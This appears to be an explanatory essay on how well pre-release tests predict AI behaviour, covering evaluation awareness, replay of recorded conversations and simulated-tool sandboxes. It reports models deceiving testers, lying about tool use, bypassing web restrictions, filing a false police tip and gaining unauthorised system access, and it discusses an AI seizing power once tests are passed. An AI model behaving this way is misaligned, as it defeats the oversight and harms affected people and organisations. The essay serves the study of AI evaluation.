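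The comparison with factoring is still loose. Mathematicians have good reasons to think factoring large numbers is hard, but nobody has shown that faking a bank account is hard. The overseer also controls everything the agent reads in a test, including the results of the agent's own checks.

Christiano suggested partly getting round the problem by describing the input instead of producing it. An overseer might ask whether the model would behave badly on any input that contained the factors, without knowing what they are. To answer, the overseer would have to understand the model's internal workings well enough to trace what it would do with such an input. Another suggestion is to edit the model so that it always treats the trigger condition as met. But this could raise false alarms about harmless abilities, such as predicting what a hostile opponent would do. A model could also implement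 the condition in such a tangled way that nobody could find it.

### Resets, learning and staged opportunities

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are much more optimistic about what overseers can learn from tests. In their essay *AI is easy to control*, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they argue that developers can run many experiments on an AI in a variety of simulated environments and reset its memory each time. They say this makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and prevents the AI from adapting to the experimenters.

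Byrnes objects that experiments on an AI would not work if it keeps learning. He was writing in 2023 about language models, whose weights stay the same while they reason, and he expects the most powerful future systems to be more like brains. Even reading the morning newspaper would change such a system's weights, and earlier experiments might no longer describe it. In the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose replied that developers can include the learning in their experiments by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments, and can return it to an earlier state whenever they want.

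Belrose's reply deals with only part of the problem. If the purchasing agent updated its weights after every negotiation, the furniture maker could save a copy each evening and test it as thoroughly as a model with fixed weights. But the version that will exist after another hundred negotiations depends on what suppliers write during them. Until those negotiations happen, the company can test only stand-ins for that version, trained on invented emails.

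Nate Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, doubts that staged situations will fool an AI for long, because it will have many ways to tell real options from fake ones. Developers can design a simulation that their theory says is equivalent to the real situation, but they can test that theory only in the real situation. Soares points out that first theories often fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at high energies. Scientists can usually learn from such a failure and try again, but they might not get the chance if the failure let an AI take control.

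Mikhail Samin makes a similar objection in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. The objection applies to an AI that is smart enough, already wants something different enough from what people want, and has a mind that its developers don't understand. Samin argues that the developers couldn't trick such an AI into mistaking a simulation for the real world "where it can finally take over".

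Pope answered that Soares, who wrote that he had only skimmed the essay, had badly misunderstood it. Pope and Belrose called AIs "white boxes" because developers can adjust the network directly, which gives them more control than rewards and punishments give over people. They did not mean that anybody understands the network's inner workings. Pope also said that Soares had confused the claim that AI will easily learn to base its decisions on human values with the much weaker claim that it will know what those values are.

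Pope's reply, which he said was itself based on a brief skim, did not address the point about staged options. But he expects AI to become aligned with people before it becomes capable of destroying civilisation. If so, it may not matter whether the AI can recognise a real chance to seize power, because it won't want to take it. Soares expects an AI's motives to diverge from human wishes as its abilities grow, so for him its behaviour at the first real chance matters a great deal.

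Sam Marks, another commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, agrees with Belrose and Pope that developers can control an AI's inputs much better than a person's. He is very optimistic about the safety of language models not much smarter than the smartest people. He worries mainly about far more capable systems that behave well in a laboratory and then enter a world where many of their interactions, including those with other AIs, are hard to monitor.

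### What good behaviour in a test proves

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher examined an older version of this dispute. One objection to predictions of AI catastrophe, which he elsewhere calls the safety test objection, is that developers could keep an advanced AI in a closed environment that recreates real situations, test it many times, and release it only if it always behaved well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already answered that an AI with harmful goals would also behave well in such tests, so that its developers would release it.

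Danaher compares Bostrom's answer to sceptical theism, a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists argue that people can't conclude that an evil is pointless just because it seems so, since God may have reasons that humans can't understand. Danaher worries that both arguments block ordinary learning from experience. If good behaviour is never evidence of good intentions, it is hard to see what observation could count in an AI's favour.

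Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a story about a con man. Suppose that on Wednesday somebody is due to give you a billion dollars, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you test this person by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills. An altruist would hand them over, but so would a con man, so you learn almost nothing. In terms of probability,

odds of a con man after the test = odds before × P(hands over the bill | con man) ÷ P(hands over the bill | altruist)

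The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. Here it is about 1, so the test barely changes the odds, and repeating it doesn't help.

Yudkowsky accepts that short-term behaviour can't provide strong evidence about a strategic AI's long-term intentions. He thinks other evidence could, such as a permanent log of the AI's thinking that captured its first intention to hide something. He also rejects the comparison with theism, because it is easy to explain why a con man would practise a warm handshake but much harder to explain how malaria serves a greater good.

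The same calculation shows when tests do work. Suppose the furniture maker thinks there is an 80% chance that its agent is honest, a 15% chance that it is careless and would accept half of the bribes suppliers offer, and a 5% chance that it is dishonest but accepts a bribe only when it knows the offer is real. If the agent refuses ten staged bribes, the chance that it is careless falls to about 0.02%. The chance that it is honest rises to about 94%, but more tests cannot raise it beyond that, because an honest agent and a dishonest one would both refuse every staged bribe.

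Now suppose the dishonest agent fails to recognise one test in ten and takes the bribe in those cases. If its mistakes were independent, ten refusals would reduce the chance that the agent is dishonest to about 2%, and fifty to 0.03%. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on how reliably an AI can recognise tests.

Carlsmith describes the problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". He calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI a real option to go rogue and succeed. Developers have to train and test the AI on safe inputs, then rely on it to behave well on dangerous ones, where a failure could be irreversible. Fewer inputs are safe as an AI becomes more capable, because even talking to a system that is very good at manipulation might be dangerous.

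Carlsmith sees some hope of predicting how an AI will behave in situations that developers can't test. He is confident that his best friend, Bob, wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. An AI also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one, and developers can test it on safe inputs far more thoroughly than they could test a person. Carlsmith thinks this might eventually justify trusting an AI with roughly human abilities more than anyone would trust a human offered the same power.

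He is less optimistic about behavioural tests when an AI is deliberately deceiving its developers, since a good enough deceiver would behave just like a safe AI. He suggests first ruling out deception with other methods, such as inspecting the AI's internal workings. Developers could then study how the AI's behaviour changes across different kinds of safe input, without the AI trying to mislead them.

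Most of the furniture maker's problems are less severe. If the agent overpays for hinges, the company loses at most $20,000 and can correct the agent before the next order. Having no room for mistakes matters when a single failure could do lasting damage.

### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) treat a model's ability to tell tests from real use separately from its tendency to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. They measured the ability by showing 12 models 746 records of interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would cause anyone concrete harm.

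The scores, known as AUROC, are the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three closed-source families the newest model scored highest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had tested nine models on 1,000 records and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for records of agents at work.

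These figures depend on how researchers collect the records. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared rated real conversations written by one Claude model the most realistic. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. The real conversations also came from public sources, which may differ from a company's traffic. Asking a model directly whether something is a test probably shows the upper limit of its ability to recognize tests, because it might never consider the question otherwise. But a model could hide that ability by answering dishonestly, and nobody has ruled this out.

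Suppose a deceiver scores 0.89 and its ratings of tests and of real situations follow bell curves of equal width. To mistake only one test in a thousand for a real opportunity, it would have to pass up about 91% of its real opportunities. Even then, a thousand independent tests would have a 63% chance of catching it. An overseer with the weights can easily run a thousand tests, but they may not be independent, because they may all share the same unrealistic details. A real chance to seize power might also be much easier to recognise than the ordinary chats and coding sessions in these studies.

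Researchers have also counted how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning, and the rates vary widely. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in tests of whether models exploit flaws in their tasks, but notes that models probably sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

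Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this silent recognition in six models with downloadable weights. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference gave them a measure that distinguished real chats from questions in an honesty test, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that it had recognised the test, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers would contain one. An overseer who reads only a model's outputs could therefore miss most cases in which it recognises a test.

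### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it concludes its actions have no real consequences. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got higher safety scores. Recognition may not have caused the refusals, since a blatantly harmful request both looks like a test and gives a model good reason to refuse.

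Stronger evidence comes from steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity while it runs. The same paper cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that steering a model's awareness of tests changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave during a test as it did with real users.

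The same paper reports contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Both results could be true if models often recognise tests without saying so, because whether a model mentions a test would then reveal little about whether it had recognised one. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model that is good at one may be poor at another.

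Some evaluators already consider this problem serious enough to affect their conclusions. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

At present, a simple false statement can sometimes change a model's apparent view of its situation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to print a marker when it recognised a test. The marker almost disappeared when researchers added a line to the instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model. These results are some evidence against Soares for current models, but a more capable model might learn that overseers put such lines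 in their tests.

An overseer with the weights can also try to suppress the model's recognition of a test by steering, instead of building a perfectly realistic test. But strong steering can damage the model's other abilities. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, one model returned empty answers at some settings. Suppressing recognition also doesn't create the situation the overseer wants to study. For example, an agent that no longer recognises a fake bank account as a test may still notice that its payments never arrive.

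## Replaying recorded conversations with a new model

An overseer who can't invent realistic inputs may be able to reuse real ones. The furniture maker has hundreds of email threads between its old purchasing agent and suppliers. It can cut off a thread after one of the supplier's emails and have a new agent write the next reply. Because the supplier's emails are real, the company doesn't need a model of how suppliers write. It also doesn't need importance weights, because it runs the new agent directly.

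OpenAI has tested this method on ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on users' recorded conversations to forecast how often each model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
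2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Another language model, the grader, decides whether each reply shows each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that do is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader reads real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

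In the notation used earlier, for any one kind of misbehaviour,

forecast = average of π_new(bad reply | h) over histories h from the old model's conversations

real rate = average of π_new(bad reply | h) over histories h from the new model's conversations

Both lines use the same policy. Apart from sampling noise, the forecast can be wrong because users bring the new model different histories, or because the replay doesn't run the model exactly as the live product does.

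The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026 by users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

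The main test was GPT-5.4, because OpenAI made its forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. The team registered a first set of forecasts for it on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It later corrected two errors in the figures it compared the forecasts with, and both corrections made the replay look worse.

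### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's older tests use conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests cover nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 cases over three releases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the older tests in 7 (54%).

Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where the tests found no bad replies from either model and so predicted no change. Excluding the extremism cases, the replay was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the older tests in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the older tests 9 times.

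Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so an overseer can't tell which forecasts the 92% applies to. It can see only which forecasts predict a large change. By the study's rounded figures, the replay predicted at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10. In one of those 10, it predicted that bad replies about self-harm would fall by more than 80% with GPT-5.2, but they fell by only about 10%.

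The replay also forecasts the rates themselves. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
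| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools had tripled, and the replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. The replay did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

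OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a log scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error is either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently about a hundred times as common as others, and the old model's rates already show most of this pattern. In the published results for GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast. Both methods have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

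The registered test gave a similar result. It scored each forecast by the probability the forecast had given to the number of bad replies that the grader later counted. The replay scored better than an assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Selecting the categories with large changes favours the replay, because an assumption of no change is by definition wrong by at least that much in them.

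An overseer would still have one reason to prefer the replay to assuming no change, which can never give a warning. OpenAI would have learned from the replay that lying about tools was about to become much more common. The overseer would have to accept some false alarms and some missed increases, as with calculator hacking.

The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the audit would catch rarer misbehaviour. OpenAI does not expect the replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

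### Changed users and an imperfect replay

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, after its release. This lets them split each error into two factors:

forecast ÷ real rate = (replay of GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ real rate)

GPT-5.4 writes all the replies, so the first factor measures the effect of GPT-5.4's users bringing it different conversations. The second measures how far the replay differs from the live product. If one factor is above 1 and the other below, they can partly cancel.

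Imperfect replay was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so imperfect replay must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay system ran the model differently from the live product, a discrepancy they have since fixed. A harder problem is that a tool's response can depend on things outside the conversation, such as files that have changed since.

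OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that the replay has improved. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, the rates of forbidden content were off by a median of 1.2 times, which was mostly consistent with chance. But this checks only the second factor. OpenAI could not fairly check its pre-release forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay system too much.

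The small effect of changed conversations helps overseers, because even a perfect replay of old conversations would have given poor forecasts if users had behaved very differently with GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and the real rates came from one to three weeks after release, when users had had little time to change their habits. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen if a new model could do something quite new. For example, a chatbot that became able to make payments would start receiving requests that no old conversation contains.

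Conversations can also change while the model stays the same. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during the same period, which may explain some of this variation. The researchers conclude that they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations.

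### Whether a replay looks like a test

Replaying real conversations avoids many of the clues that reveal an artificial test. To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own interactions and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They report that it classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, which included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

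The model's reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes about real conversations involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

In replays, GPT-5.2's reasoning also rarely included references to being tested. They appeared in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 26.8% of the scheming scenarios. As with other models, GPT-5.2 might have recognised a test without referring to it.

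These results come from a model replaying its own conversations. A new model would instead read replies written by a different model, and a capable one might notice that they don't sound like its own. Later evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of employees' coding tasks in which a language model simulated the tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Astra may have recognized the test from the simulated responses, but the original records came from several models, so part of the difference may be due to Astra itself.

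A replay also can't show how a model would respond to an opportunity its predecessor never had, such as control of a company's bank account.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Few people outside OpenAI can use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these chats.

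Forecasts from replaying WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common, but often couldn't tell which model is better.

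Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, and that reasoning helps the grader detect deception. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the deception categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that WildChat elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to the real-world rate. This is encouraging because no model in the original chats could have shown the researchers this behaviour. The forecasts were much worse for six categories involving tool use and long tasks, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the chats had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

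None of these auditors would need the model's weights, because they could get its replies through ordinary paid access. OpenAI's forecasts were more accurate because it had better records of what people ask, so its advantage over outsiders in this case was knowing more about the environment.

### Single replies and what follows them

All of these forecasts are about the model's outputs. The grader judged whether each reply broke a rule, with no record of what the user did next. For example, the replay predicted 10.6 replies per 100,000 that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, and the real rate was 32.1. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown OpenAI how many users became dependent. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's separate mental-health tests, which measure whether a reply breaks the company's policy, not whether it helps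 or harms the user.

Recorded users can't react to the new model's earlier replies, so a replay can mispredict even a single reply. Suppose a new model encourages a user's delusion in 1% of its replies, but in 20% once it has already done so in the same conversation. If the old model did this in only 0.1% of its replies, very few recorded conversations contain an earlier instance, and a replay of the tenth reply would give a rate of about 1.2%. In real use, the new model would have encouraged the delusion before the tenth reply in about 9% of conversations, and the true rate would be about 2.6%.

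Williams and colleagues tried simulating more than one turn in preliminary experiments but "did not find meaningful improvements" to their estimates. The error split partly supports this. GPT-5.4's real conversations include users' reactions to its earlier replies, yet replacing them with GPT-5.2's conversations never changed a forecast by more than a factor of about 2.5. When estimating the average rate of bad replies for two similar models, users' reactions seem to matter less than the quality of the replay.

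But the researchers give no figures for these experiments. Any further turns would have needed invented user messages, and a poor imitation of users could also explain why the extra turns didn't help. Errors in the replay environment may have hidden a small improvement. Above all, the experiments measured whether extra turns improved forecasts of how often single replies break a rule, not whether they would help predict what happens to a user after fifty replies.

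OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also describes separate tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm that cover more than a single reply. A simulated user responds to each of the model's replies, because some problems may emerge only over a long exchange.

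## Sandboxes with simulated tools and computers

Replaying a recorded conversation works best when the model's next output is a message to a user. An agent's next output is often a command, such as a database search or a payment, and the agent can't continue until something responds. Suppose the furniture maker's old agent asked a supplier's website for the price of 10,000 hinges. If the new agent asks for the price of 12,000, the old records contain no answer. The company can let the agent use the real website, or it can invent a response in a sandbox, which simulates part of the environment so that the agent can act without real effects.

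### Different kinds of sandbox

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to mean a controlled environment for testing an AI system at limited risk, with ways to isolate the system, monitor it, intervene and keep evidence. This includes supervised trials in the real world as well as simulations. The word thus covers several kinds of test, which support different conclusions.

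| Kind | What it is | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted execution | Limits on the files, networks and other resources a program can reach | Whether the program stays within the limits | How the world outside would respond |
| Simulator | An artificial model of the surroundings | How an agent acts over many steps, at low risk and as often as needed | Whether the real surroundings would respond in the same way |
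| Digital twin | A virtual copy of a particular thing, such as a warehouse, linked to it by data | What is happening to the real thing, and what might happen under other conditions | Whether the agent is safe to deploy |
| Cyber range | A contained network for practising attack and defence | How an attack unfolds and how defenders respond | Whether the attack would cause physical harm |
| Regulatory sandbox | A limited trial under a regulator's supervision | How a supervised pilot goes | Whether the technology is sound |

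The furniture maker might combine several of these by running the agent on an isolated computer, connecting it to a program that imitates suppliers, and giving it a copy of the company's stock records that updates every hour. The isolation would keep a mistaken payment from reaching the bank, but the company would still not know how the bank would have handled it.

Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule for such combinations, under which a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. Their example is a hypothetical robot that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object, because the simulator had an idealised gripper and a perfectly regular clock. More tests in the same simulator would not have revealed either problem. Likewise, 10,000 simulated negotiations would be poor evidence about payments if the simulated bank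 accepted every payment.

### Realism against isolation

The philosopher David Chalmers considered a much stricter sandbox in *The Singularity* (2010). He asked whether people could develop an advanced AI inside a virtual world, watch how it behaved, and release it only if it seemed benign. But he argued that a perfectly leakproof world, which nothing could escape, would be pointless. People must at least be able to observe an AI for it to be useful to them, and they would learn nothing from a test that let no information out. Chalmers also expected that an AI far more intelligent than people could persuade them to release it if they communicated with it.

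With today's agents, the difficulty is more often that a sealed computer contains none of the suppliers, banks or websites the agent would deal with. Williams and colleagues point out that an agent's record can include hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation. Recreating all of these things exactly may be infeasible. Connecting an unreleased model to the real systems would make the test realistic, but the model could then leak sensitive information or damage something during a test meant to detect such behavior before it causes harm.

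### Tests that reached real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. The models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

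ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes a case from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

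A simulated police site could have revealed that the model would submit a false tip, but not what would happen to the tip unless the site's designers knew how the department filters spam. Similarly, a fake supplier website could show the furniture maker whether its agent would order hinges by mistake, but not whether the supplier would notice the mistake before shipping them.

Some tests of hacking skills had more serious results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In other tests, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI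 cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

An overseer may not know which of its tests were isolated. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth in records that the first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million records.

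*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. These changes should make accidents less likely, but anyone who wants to test an agent on websites now needs a substitute for live ones.

### A language model in place of the tools

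A second language model can substitute for the real tools. When the agent issues a command, this model takes the command and the record so far and generates what the real tool would probably have returned. In the earlier notation, it supplies Ê(o | h, a), an estimate of how the environment would respond. Nobody has to program a copy of each tool, which is useful when an agent can call hundreds of them. But the model's responses may not match what is in a particular database, and they have to be consistent with each other. If it invents a stock level of 8,000 hinges, a second search a moment later should return the same number.

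Williams and colleagues tested this approach on about 120,000 records of coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They chose the records at random from those for which they had the complete state of the code. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

- The original record. If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce faults such as a brief service failure, which is important because unexpected faults often lead to misbehaviour. This helps less when the new agent takes a very different path.
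- A copy of the code as it was at the time. The simulator can run many commands on the copy and return the real results.
- A searchable database of commands and responses from other conversations, which shows what a tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

The second aid is barely a simulation, because the commands really run. The fourth keeps a little of the risk of live access, because an agent can obtain restricted data without changing anything on a website. Obtaining such data was the unwanted action in some of Anthropic's cases.

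To measure realism, the researchers used a judge based on GPT-5.4. The judge saw the beginning of a record followed by two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of the four aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested separately also helped.

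The judge could have looked for differences between the agents as well as between the tools' responses, an advantage it had because GPT-5.4 was the agent in the real versions and GPT-5.5 in the simulated ones. The researchers also alternated between improving the judge's instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds. However, the tool simulator was GPT-5.4, so the judge may have shared its blind spots. An agent under test might also notice something that the judge missed, and GPT-6 Astra may have recognised the simulated responses in OpenAI's later replays.

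When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real records. This result is more useful for forecasting than the judge's assessment of appearances, because it tests the rate the overseer wants to predict. But GPT-5.4 was likely to follow much the same path as before, and the original record helps the simulator most when that happens. A new model that worked differently would depend more on responses the simulator invented.

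### Realistic responses and correct ones

A simulator can be perfectly realistic and still be wrong about a particular case. Suppose the furniture maker's bank rejects 30% of its payments, for reasons that don't appear in any of the company's records. A judge who had only those records couldn't tell the real bank from a simulated one that rejected 30% of payments at random. But the simulated bank would match the real bank's decision on a given payment only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A cruder simulator that accepted every payment would match 70% of the time, although a judge would soon become suspicious because it never rejected one.

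Which simulator is better depends on what the overseer wants to know. A company testing how often the agent mishandles a rejected payment needs the realistic simulator, because the crude one never rejects a payment. But the realistic simulator is worse for predicting whether this week's payment will go through. OpenAI was estimating rates over many tasks, so realism was a reasonable aim.

Even for rates, a difference too small for most judges to notice can matter over many steps. Let e again be the simulator's largest error in the odds at any one step. For a judge who knows both sets of odds exactly and compares one real response with one simulated one,

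chance of picking the real response ≥ ½ + e/2

at the step where the simulator is least accurate. Suppose this perfect judge never did better than 50.5%, which is how often OpenAI's judge picked the real version of a turn. Then e could be at most 1%. By the earlier formula for accumulated errors, a forecast could still be off by as much as 63 percentage points after 100 steps. An imperfect judge gives no such guarantee, so the possible error is larger still.

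Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that graders who all read the same distorted simulation can agree with one another and still be wrong about reality. Caban also cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular tests for agents. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

Caban suggests estimating the total loss in a test by multiplying the fractions that each stage preserves. If, for illustration, the tasks preserve 70% of what the test should measure, the simulation 80% and the grading 75%, only 42% remains. Caban presents this as a rough guide. The calculation assumes that the stages fail independently, which is optimistic if one company's models write the tasks, simulate the tools and grade the results.

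Researchers often call the difference between a system's performance in tests and in use the evaluation gap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. These problems concern the agent's behaviour, but even if an agent behaved identically in a sandbox and in the real world, its actions could have different results.

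### Smart-home tests that failed in a real home

To measure how often this happens, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran the same smart-home tasks in a simulator and on real devices. They call the main quantity false clearance risk:

false clearance risk = P(fails in the real home | passes in the simulator)

In 240 trials, a fixed plan switched lights on or off, and the simulator passed every trial. The researchers then applied four definitions of success to the real lights, using a camera as an independent check. They counted the camera's readings only if they had first confirmed that it could distinguish the light's two states. They also ran 32 trials with an AI agent that chose its own actions, all of which the simulator had passed.

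| Definition of success | Real failures, fixed plan (240 passes) | Real failures, AI agent (32 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Completion: the software returns the new state as soon as the command finishes | 240 | 32 |
| Reported state: the software gives the new state when checked after a set delay | 20 | 4 |
| Observed effect: the camera sees the change at that time | 42 | 12 |
| Settled effect: the light ends up in the right state | 0 | 0 |

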